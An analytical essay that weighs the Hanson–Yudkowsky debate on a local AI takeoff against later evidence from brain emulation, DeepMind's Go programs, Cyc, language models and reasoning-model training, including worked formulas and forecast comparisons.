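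Brain emulation has come furthest with small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the most advanced simulation of the whole worm reproduces its basic movements. But the simulation's connection strengths are fixed, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, and models of the whole fly brain that reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Other teams have imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and are still correcting the software's tracing of the cells. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion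 synapses.

Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without any real person's wiring. No one has recorded every electrical spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Most wiring maps lack the molecular detail that determines how a connection behaves, and researchers can't yet infer function from structure alone. Learning may be the hardest part to emulate, because researchers can't watch the same synapses across a brain change over several days. Methods sharp enough to show individual synapses at that scale destroy the tissue.

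Brain emulation is closer than it was in 2008, though 1a3orn wrote in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that it seemed just as distant. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording methods now capture about a hundred times as much data as they did then. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. But emulating a human brain is still a very long way off. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours.

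Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the field's funding at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Hanson had expected dozens of groups to attempt emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, but investors chose AI instead.

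Hanson's range of two to six decades runs from 2028 to 2068, so his forecast for emulation could still come true. The 2026 post describes one way this could happen. Advanced AI could do the analysis and leave mainly the physical work of slicing and imaging, after which a human emulation might take a year or more. Emulation would then arrive within Hanson's range, but after AI and with its help.

### How much the outcome should count

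AI systems now prove new theorems. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Aaronson asked himself whether he would have seen a few weeks of AI news from 2026 as the start of a singularity had he read it twenty years earlier, and answered "yes, absolutely". Robotics has lagged, and Aaronson noted that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Hanson's respondents had put language far ahead of robotic grasping, so they predicted the order of progress better than its timing.

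Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation, but the two men's views in 2008 were close enough that this is only weak evidence in his favour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Hanson's "more likely" left a 40% chance that AI would come first, and that Yudkowsky would have said 80%. The likelihood ratio would then be two to one for Yudkowsky. The date of arrival is even weaker evidence, because both men allowed for a wide range of dates. If Hanson had given the 2020s a 5% chance and Yudkowsky 8%, an arrival in that decade would favour Yudkowsky by only 1.6 to one.

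Hanson's later forecasts deserve a harsher verdict because they were narrower and he had more evidence. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written after GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared, he put his median for human-level AI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. If "pretty sure" means he gave it a 5% chance of arriving in that period, a rival forecaster who spread a 70% chance evenly over the next century gave it 21%. Its arrival within the thirty years would then favour the rival by about four to one.

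Hanson also still thought emulation was a bit more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He explained that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one wave of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI in the 1980s. He preferred to judge progress by how much employers pay for AI compared with human workers. By that measure he could still win his bet, which runs into the 2050s, but his forecast that emulation would come first already looks very poor.

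### Emulation and the case against a local takeoff

Hanson's general argument against a local takeoff does not depend on emulation, but he worked it out in most detail for emulations, the kind of AI he said he understood best. He couldn't imagine many different ways to build one, so he thought the leading project could hardly be more than a year ahead (p. 89). That project would then have to make its emulations cheap through many small savings, and a rival might overtake it while it did so. The one-year figure applies to emulation, and it would take separate evidence to show that leads among AI firms are similarly limited.

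In one respect, emulation was a harder case for Hanson than language models are. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* reproduces an exchange in which Yudkowsky described a sharp threshold, with teams all over the world improving their techniques until emulations suddenly begin to run well and give the economy a centralized shock. Hanson replied, "Exactly." Language models are useful well below human level, and their developers sell each version. So although Hanson was wrong about emulation, language models lack this threshold, which would have favoured the leader.

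Other objections also apply to AI, where they are harder for Hanson to answer. Carl Shulman argued on page 93 that the leader could scan a few able people who shared an ideology and run millions of copies of them, creating a group more united than any cartel in history. Hanson answered that commercial projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that copies would quarrel, as twins do. An AI's weights are just as easy to copy, but its copies need not have human rivalries, so Hanson's point about quarrels is weaker for AI.

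A more serious problem for Hanson is that he had the same reason for expecting AI to take centuries and for doubting that any team could leap ahead by finding one last missing tool. In 2017 he told Yudkowsky that a few simple, general tools would never be enough for human-level AI, because broad ability takes complex combinations of tools and a great deal of detail. If AI advanced faster than he expected because a few simple methods supplied most of the abilities needed, his argument about locality is weaker too. If the main reason was that companies spent far more on computing power, he was wrong about the date but could still be right that no single project will leave the rest behind.

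## The Go programs of 2016 and 2017

In March 2016, while a program called AlphaGo was beating one of the world's best Go players, Yudkowsky first claimed that events supported his side of the debate. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London that Google owned. Yudkowsky made the claim again in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor that had not studied any human games. Hanson answered him both times.

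### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that reduced the search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, which let the program concentrate on a few promising moves. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could judge a line of play without playing it to the end.

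DeepMind trained these networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It predicted 57% of moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then played against older versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. This copy beat the original in over 80% of their games. DeepMind then had the copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner from that position.

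During a match AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations. It followed one line at a time from the current position, and at each step it took the move with the highest score:

score = average result of the move so far + bonus

The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search had already tried it. The search therefore tried likely moves first, but kept returning to them only if they led to good results. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and updated every move along the line with this average. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

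AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 176 graphics chips beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero and its margin

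AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. Before each move, a tree search of 1,600 steps used the network's output to work out better probabilities. At the end of the game the program had, for every position, the network's guess, the search's improved guess and the eventual winner. Training then reduced this error:

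error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result (+1 or −1) and v is the network's estimate of it, while π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network gave to each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) If the network gave a move 10% and the search, after looking ahead, gave it 80%, the move adds 0.8 × 2.3, or about 1.8, to the error. It would have added only about 0.2 if the network had also given it 80%. Training therefore brings the network closer to what the search found. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

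After 36 hours of this, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to nil. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. The table gives its ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Version | Learned from | Chips used to play | Elo | Best-known result |
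|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then the newer self-play method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

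The finished program needed four TPUs to play, but training it took far more. The three-day training run consisted of 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 150 moves, that makes over nine years of playing time, so DeepMind must have run more than a thousand games at once.

### What Yudkowsky concluded

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that everything about AlphaGo matched his "local" model of progress. One company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of the rest, even though it had published its method for the October version. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and it had started over on most of the details. He recalled pointing out in 2008 that AI companies did not trade modules, and Hanson replying that this would change as AI improved. Yudkowsky wrote that companies still did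 not trade modules, although AI had improved.

Yudkowsky posted this during the third game. AlphaGo then lost the fourth with some plainly bad moves, and he added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated his post, which had mostly described play so strong that people could no longer spot its mistakes. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that people might still sometimes beat such machines for longer than he had expected. This correction has held up well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that opponents trained to exploit much later Go programs could still defeat them.

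AlphaGo Zero gave him a stronger case. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, drew four conclusions from it:

- The program had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and played better for it, although Hanson expected accumulated knowledge to be what held back rapid gains.
- Its design was simpler than that of its predecessors.
- A single laboratory had pulled ahead without needing components from a wider market.
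- Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

In the same post he admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He concluded, as he would again in 2021, that reality was further from Hanson's view than his own view was.

### Hanson's answers

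In 2016 Hanson replied that a Go program was too narrow in scope to compare with general AI. He had never denied that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a big leap in one product. But an AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have the scope of a nation. Nations, he argued, grow much more steadily than firms because they combine the work of many teams, and a big nation that shut out outside ideas would hurt itself badly. He therefore did not think AlphaGo stood out from other software.

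Hanson also said what evidence would persuade him: a dataset of software projects that recorded the scope, cost and value of each innovation, the size of the team and how much the team shared with others. If some kind of AI software turned out to be both unusually general and unusually lumpy, one could use the data to estimate the chance that a single small team would gain a large part of the value of general AI. The request is demanding but reasonable, because both men were arguing from a handful of famous cases.

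Hanson answered the 2017 post with his argument that broad ability takes complex combinations of simple tools. Computer scientists already had many tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought that finding one more tool was very weak evidence about whether a few of them would be enough for broad ability, and that the complexity of the broadest systems people had built would be better evidence. Language models later became an obvious place to look for it.

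Some readers on LessWrong thought Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's single network replaced a complicated combination of existing tools rather than adding to them. This criticism is fair, because Hanson's argument allows for new tools but gives no reason to expect one to make the old combination unnecessary.

Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that Hanson could always answer that today's systems were too narrow, and asked what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson replied in March 2018 that two big advances in a row would count for more than one. He compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He also proposed citations as a test. The distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most fields of research, and if progress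 in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated.

Hanson himself noticed a flaw in the citation test within days. Citations may reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next best or a thousand times better. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from one team working on one game, so they are closer to one advance and its follow-up than to two independent advances. In the interview summarised in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again said that big, lumpy innovations could change his mind.

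### Discarded knowledge

Within Go, the evidence for Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge is very good, because DeepMind directly compared its self-taught program with a second network that had the same layout but was trained to predict expert moves. The second network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

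AlphaGo Zero still relied on knowledge, which it learned during training. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations nobody had known. Its finished weights were full of what Hanson called content. This counts against him because a single system produced the content in a few days, whereas he expected content to accumulate through many contributors.

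The program could do this because it had the exact rules. It always knew which moves were legal, what the board would look like after each one and who had won at the end, so it could practise as much as its computers allowed. It needed a great deal of practice, too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reckoned that a keen player might get through 44,000 games in a lifetime, and AlphaGo Zero played over a hundred times as many in three days. (The same commenter put the total for all human players at around five trillion, which makes the program look very efficient. Others objected that people learn mainly by studying problems and discussing games.)

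Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. That is true, but it does not show that AI could learn as quickly where no simulator exists. A medical researcher cannot try a drug on five million patients over a weekend, and another commenter noted that most of what anyone knows about a distant country comes from other people. The AlphaGo Zero result should carry over to fields where a computer can check answers exactly, such as formal mathematics, but it is little evidence about the rest of the economy.

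### The simpler design

Silver and Hassabis (2017) list three simplifications in *AlphaGo Zero*. The program took only the stones as input, with no hand-designed features. It used one network instead of two, and it dropped the quick simulated games.

DeepMind also trained four networks on the same games, and gave each the same search, to measure how much the network's design mattered. Residual layers, which add their input to their output and so make very deep networks easier to train, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions added about another 600. This is the clearest support for Yudkowsky in the episode, because a few changes to the architecture produced large gains with the data held fixed.

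The Go programs are weaker evidence that a team could keep its insights to itself. Residual layers came from published research on image recognition, and the basic method of tree search came from earlier Go programmers. As Yudkowsky said, DeepMind did not buy modules from anyone, but it took important parts of its design from other people's papers.

The simpler approach also took more computation. David Wu's program KataGo, which also started from random play, reached the level of Facebook's copy of AlphaGo Zero with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found that many of the savings came from general methods, but some came from building in facts about Go. For example, KataGo learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. Comparing these predictions with the final board identified the areas it had misjudged, so it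 could learn from fewer games than if it had been trained only on who won. Knowledge specific to Go was therefore still useful, although a laboratory with enough chips could do without it.

The method did work in games other than Go. Silver (2018) reported results for one program, AlphaZero, in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. A commenter on LessWrong had doubted that the approach would suit chess without changes, but within weeks AlphaZero was beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The commenter then estimated, on admittedly rough assumptions, that Stockfish might have improved about as much with the same computing power. If so, AlphaZero's main achievement in chess was to match decades of specialised work with a single simple method. Hanson could reply that three board games still involve a far narrower range of tasks than an economy does.

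### One laboratory in front

DeepMind was clearly ahead in 2017. Yudkowsky suggested that others could not build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using ideas that were already public.

The lead did not last. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) records that Facebook released an open-source program that beat top human players 20–0, and that PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, won an international competition in 2018. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes PhoenixGo as based on the design of AlphaGo Zero, with a trained network that anyone can use. It also lists Leela, whose volunteers pooled their computers to train their own network. By Wu's figures, Facebook's run used 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, while KataGo later needed fewer than 30 chips for 19 days.

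Yudkowsky was therefore right that one company can quickly overtake specialists who have spent years on a problem. But a foom also requires the leader to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage, and DeepMind's rivals had comparable Go programs within about a year or two. DeepMind helped them by publishing its methods, which it might not have done with more at stake. The episode is fair evidence that a local jump can happen, which Hanson had already allowed for in single products, but poor evidence that the lead would last.

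### How far ahead of trend

The claim about speed depends on where one starts counting. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took over 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. Yudkowsky's two years cover only the last part of that period, though progress was fast then, with DeepMind gaining about 2,000 Elo points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero.

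In September 2021 Paul Christiano tried to work out how unusual this was, in a written discussion with Yudkowsky. He used a graph of Go progress that someone had drawn up in 2014, before AlphaGo. At first he measured strength in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps, and put DeepMind five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that this unit made the jump look smaller than it was, and asked about Elo. Christiano then reckoned that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and that DeepMind's best system stood about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012:

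3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, made in about 5 years, so 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and a little more because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate the gaps at the top. That left seven to nine years, but his best overall guess was ten, which he agreed was much larger than his first estimate. Much of the jump came from AlphaGo's successors. He put the version that beat Fan Hui roughly on the old trend.

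Yudkowsky's lost bet makes it hard to give him credit for foresight here. By 1a3orn's test, AlphaGo counts in his favour only if Hanson would have been even more surprised, and Hanson had published no forecast for Go. Yudkowsky also remembered the best forecasters giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Another participant in a later discussion found that forecasts on two public sites had put the chance at about 65% just before the match, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only a select group of forecasters. The larger surprise had come in January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui.

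The jump still supports his narrower point that AI can improve very quickly without redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero's network and search improved each other, but people wrote the learning rule, and it stayed the same throughout. This makes a fast takeoff somewhat more plausible, and the argument for one now depends less on recursive self-improvement than it did in 2008.

Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had been working on Go, which let a well-funded company get a long way by adding engineers and computers. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology grew more valuable and attracted more investment, and he thought deep learning was already turning into an ordinary industry with fairly predictable progress. But he granted that if AIs came to improve AI the way AlphaZero had improved at Go, progress would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky expected general AI to behave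 differently from an ordinary industry, and said this was a large part of why it worried him more than other technologies.

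## What language models say about knowledge, design and insight

Hanson responded to the Go programs by saying that a board game is too narrow and that broad systems would be better evidence. Language models, the broadest AI systems built so far, provide evidence on three questions he and Yudkowsky debated between 2008 and 2011: how much AI needs the knowledge people have already accumulated, whether one simple system can do many kinds of task, and whether progress takes a few deep insights or thousands of small ones.

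### Cyc and hand-coded knowledge

Cyc is a store of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat's team began entering by hand in the 1980s. A programmer records that Bob is an engineer by linking the symbol for Bob to the symbol for engineer, and separate software chains such links into proofs. The company behind Cyc claims that it contains about 25 million of these statements, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

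Hanson explained why he admired Lenat's Cyc project (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 226). Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could rewrite some of its own rules for finding better rules. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that researchers overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He mentioned complaints about Cyc's logic-like format and its secrecy, and allowed that other architectures might work better. But if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own format.

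Yudkowsky replied on page 228 that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake, and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play exactly as before. Cyc might keep some simple mathematics, but the rest would be labels that meant something only to human readers. Hanson thought the test was unfair, because people whose every word turned into a random symbol could no longer hold a conversation either.

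Language models show that Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a point. Before training, software replaces each word or piece of a word with an arbitrary number. If engineers swapped the numbers for "Paris" and "cheese" throughout the training text, they would get an equally good model. The network therefore begins with meaningless symbols, as in Yudkowsky's test, and has to learn how they relate from how people use them. Once trained, it depends on those particular numbers, and scrambling them would ruin it, as Hanson said of a human speaker.

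The forecast about importing Cyc's knowledge failed. 1a3orn notes that modern systems don't need it. Hanson had already partly retreated by 2011. At Jane Street he still called Cyc impressive, but granted that its content so far was apparently not enough (p. 474). A few days later he wrote that it might need more content, or that Lenat had perhaps "sought the wrong content or format" (p. 497). The second explanation now looks right. Hanson still believed that content was the main obstacle, but had become less sure that Lenat knew how to supply it.

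### Knowledge from human text

Hanson's continuing belief that machines need a large store of knowledge has held up much better than Cyc. At Jane Street he said that machines were far behind people and would need to acquire the knowledge in human heads (p. 443). He expected a machine in a basement that had to rediscover the world by itself to stay behind. In his later summary he predicted that superintelligences would get their broad abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition (p. 498).

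Pretraining on human text is a transfer of this kind. 1a3orn points out that developers train systems like GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and that they have to choose the mixture carefully, deciding for example whether code should make up 5% or 15% of it. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, credits 18 authors for work on data, more than it credits for architecture.

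Yudkowsky also expected AI to use human knowledge. He imagined a team whose AI takes in information from the internet very quickly because it can understand it unaided (Hanson and Yudkowsky, pp. 453–454). He later called this cheating, since the AI would not have to go through college as people do (p. 478). Yudkowsky thought a few insights would produce a mind good enough to read, which would then read everything, whereas Lenat and Hanson thought a system had to know a great deal before it could read usefully.

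A language model gains knowledge and the ability to understand text together. The network reads from the start of training, at first very badly, and what it learns helps it understand the rest. This favours Hanson to some extent, because nobody has built a general AI that was already intelligent when it began to read. It also counts against him, because nobody had to prepare the network with hand-coded facts. In 2008 he wrote that raw data and the right mathematical design would not be enough for human-level intelligence, and pretraining comes close to that recipe. His best defence is that text isn't very raw, because people have already sorted the world into concepts and argued over the results.

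1a3orn found a little more support for Hanson in the game-playing systems that followed AlphaGo Zero, saying that neither DeepMind's StarCraft II agent nor OpenAI's Dota 2 agent could train without a start from human data. The StarCraft agent did first learn to imitate human players, but the Dota 2 agent started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, so only the StarCraft agent supports 1a3orn's point. OpenAI's engineers did put in human knowledge by rewarding the agent for intermediate gains such as earning gold and by writing scripts that decided which items to buy. Still, the agent shows that self-play can work without human games to copy, even in a game with hidden information and teams of five.

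### Reasoning models and the proofs of 2026

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 acquire part of their ability by practice. A developer takes a pretrained model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working. The program gives 1 to a correct attempt and 0 to a wrong one. In a common version of the method, training then makes each attempt more or less probable according to this quantity:

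advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the problem

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less probable. Over many problems, the model learns methods that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, without a person having to write out solutions. In this respect the method resembles AlphaGo Zero's training and supports Yudkowsky's side, because the system develops skills it did not copy from anyone.

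The same formula shows why the method still needs human text. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A pretrained model that can solve a certain kind of problem one time in twenty has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds one time in a million, that chance falls to about one in 16,000. A network with random weights, choosing blindly among 50,000 word pieces, would write a particular ten-piece answer about once in 10^47 tries.

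AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one player still wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. Random text almost never solves an equation, so a language model starting from scratch would have little to learn from. A developer could begin with extremely easy problems and gradually make them harder, but somebody would have to supply the sequence. Pretraining on human writing gives the model a starting point from which practice can work, so self-teaching in language models, unlike in Go, builds on inherited knowledge.

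Practice of this kind has gone furthest in mathematics. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that "Go has fallen and Math has not" (Ngo and Yudkowsky). By 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems, including answers to long-standing open problems. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them from their training text. The proofs are therefore good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim at Jane Street that a new kind of mind can produce new content far faster than the process that came before it (p. 450 of Hanson and Yudkowsky).

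The proofs are weaker evidence that an AI can do without existing human knowledge. The models had read the mathematical literature, and they used definitions and techniques that people had developed over centuries. A closer parallel to AlphaGo Zero would be a system that started from bare axioms and rediscovered modern mathematics. Mathematics also allows exact checking, which most fields do not. The proofs do count against anyone who thought that AI would stay close to what people already knew, but they don't refute Hanson's claim that it must first inherit that knowledge.

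Yudkowsky had not expected mathematics to be the hard part. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records his comment that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He considered designing molecular machinery a different order of problem. He had also told Ngo, in an exchange on 5 September 2021 reproduced by Ngo and Yudkowsky, that a system with many shallow patterns learned through self-play might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, though he thought it would need something like AlphaZero's search to give it direction. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like Go in this respect, with some new techniques. Both men predicted well, but they made these forecasts in 2021, so they don't count towards Yudkowsky's score for 2008.

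### One network for many tasks

Yudkowsky's claim that Hanson's view left no room for GPT-3 comes from that same exchange with Ngo. He supported it with an argument about the brain that he had earlier made to Hanson. People have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. Evolution never selected anyone for designing cars, so the ability must come from general-purpose machinery.

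1a3orn searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. A new search of the Jane Street transcript didn't find it either, though cars do appear there. Hanson compares intelligence to New York, whose quality lies in thousands of small things, and Yudkowsky then compares it to a car, one machine with a function (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 487). Yudkowsky also counts 52 major areas on each side of the cortex and concludes that the brain's design isn't very complicated (p. 444).

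Other passages come closer to the missing prediction. On page 482 Yudkowsky speaks of a "core trick called learning" and compares it with science, whose experimental method worked in both chemistry and biology. On page 491 he says human intelligence looks like a set of major systems working together rather than lots of little pieces. Based on these passages and the 2008 claim that an AI able to replace a biology researcher could learn many other jobs, Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting breadth. But the passages do not predict that a simple network would achieve it, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT-3 had less complexity than he was arguing for.

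Someone who held Hanson's 2011 views on intelligence should have been surprised by GPT-3. He doubted that anyone could build a machine that was "just smart in the abstract", and thought workers were useful largely because they had learned particular jobs from other people (p. 480). Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson answered that this correlation could have many causes, such as people with different talents tending to marry each other, and did not prove that a mind contained some central ability one could build into a machine (p. 481).

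But "ruled out" is too strong, because in the same summary where he gave up some ground on Cyc, Hanson cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig's view that large amounts of data beat elegant theories (p. 497). Norvig was writing about language, and a network that learns language from huge amounts of text, with no theory of grammar, is a striking example of what he meant.

The argument from car design is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on Hanson's 2017 post about AlphaGo Zero compared the mind to a toolbox. No single tool in it builds wardrobes or chests of drawers, but a carpenter can build either by combining many specialised tools. The lack of a brain area for car design shows only that the mind doesn't have a separate part for each job, and it could still have a great many separate parts. GPT-3 is better evidence than the brain on this point, because its makers know that they did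 not design one part for translation and another for arithmetic.

Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 was very intelligent. He told Ngo that it worked by "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and later in their published conversation he called it well read for its low level of intelligence. If GPT-3's breadth comes from reading, that breadth is partly evidence for Hanson's view of content. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he counted it against Yudkowsky's belief that the ability to reason comes together with the pursuit of goals, since GPT-3 could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent.

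### Rising ability without rising complexity

The comments on Hanson's 2017 post also contain a test that suits language models well. One reader asked Hanson, and anyone who agreed with him, what evidence would convince them that a foom was coming. Another reader, who found Hanson's model more convincing but was unsure, named a firm scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. In a reply, someone who appears to be Hanson accepted this as a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence.

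There is still no such consensus about the brain, but there is now a record for AI. The same reader had said such a record would show researchers adjusting part of a system by hand, finding a way for the system to learn that part, and then doing the same at a higher level. This is roughly what happened in language. Researchers once built separate systems for translation, summaries and answering questions. GPT-3 could do all of these, and 1a3orn describes it as mostly one giant transformer, the type of network the field settled on. By that description, it was simpler than AlphaGo, which combined two networks with a tree search.

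The result of the test depends on what counts as complexity. GPT-3's 175 billion weights contain a great deal of detail, filling about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the instructions for building and training it are short enough for one person to read. The complexity of the finished system has therefore grown very fast, although the part that people had to design has grown little.

Hanson's 2017 argument about complex combinations of tools was about the part that people design. With language models, training produces most of the detail, and nobody has to manage it piece by piece. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the evidence he apparently agreed to look for counted against his view.

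Developments since then have supported Hanson more. To build a leading AI system, developers now take a network that predicts text, train it further in several stages, and connect it to search engines, programs that run code, and files in which it can keep notes. Much of this surrounding software is ordinary engineering of the kind Hanson described. However, the network still does most of the reasoning and often chooses which tool to use.

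### Ten insights or thousands

The number of insights matters because it affects how far ahead one team can get. When an audience member at Jane Street raised this, Hanson answered that a team might have thirty insights its rivals lacked, while the rivals had thirty of their own (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 486). If only one insight matters, one team is likely to have it while the others do not.

A simple model makes the point more exact. Suppose two teams are equally good, all insights are worth the same, and chance decides which team finds each one. With n insights, the typical gap between the teams is about √n:

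| Insights that matter | Typical gap | Gap as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | about 3 | about 32% |
| 1,000 | about 32 | about 3% |

If Yudkowsky was right about the number of insights, one team could easily gain a lead of several insights by luck. If Hanson was right, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, and leaks between the teams would shrink the gap further.

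Yudkowsky used an encyclopedia of cognitive science to compare what researchers understood with what they did not, and estimated that understanding the rest would take "about ten" more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality (pp. 444–445). He was confident that the number was more than one and less than a thousand, but admitted that the estimate was mostly intuition. A little later, just after Hanson said that an AI would need a whole series of architectural insights to outcompete everyone, Yudkowsky said it might need only one or two (p. 450).

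Yudkowsky's argument for a low number of insights rested on the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He reckoned that at least 90% of it was junk, leaving at most 75 megabytes of instructions for the whole body, including the brain. He thought a design that small could not contain a thousand deep mathematical ideas. Language models fit this picture rather well, since a short program produces hundreds of gigabytes of learned detail. But a design's length is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Researchers may need thousands of experiments, most of them failures, to arrive at a page of code.

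Hanson based his estimate on studies of innovation. He wrote that most of the value comes from many small improvements and that useful insights of very wide scope are rare (p. 496). He thought the sizes of insights probably followed something like a power law, with a few large ones and very many small ones. Such a distribution can make both men look right, because a few large insights can supply much of the value even when the small ones together supply most of it. Suppose a technology rests on a thousand insights, and the value of each is proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the second is worth half as much as the first. The ten largest then supply 39% of the total value and the other 990 supply 61%.

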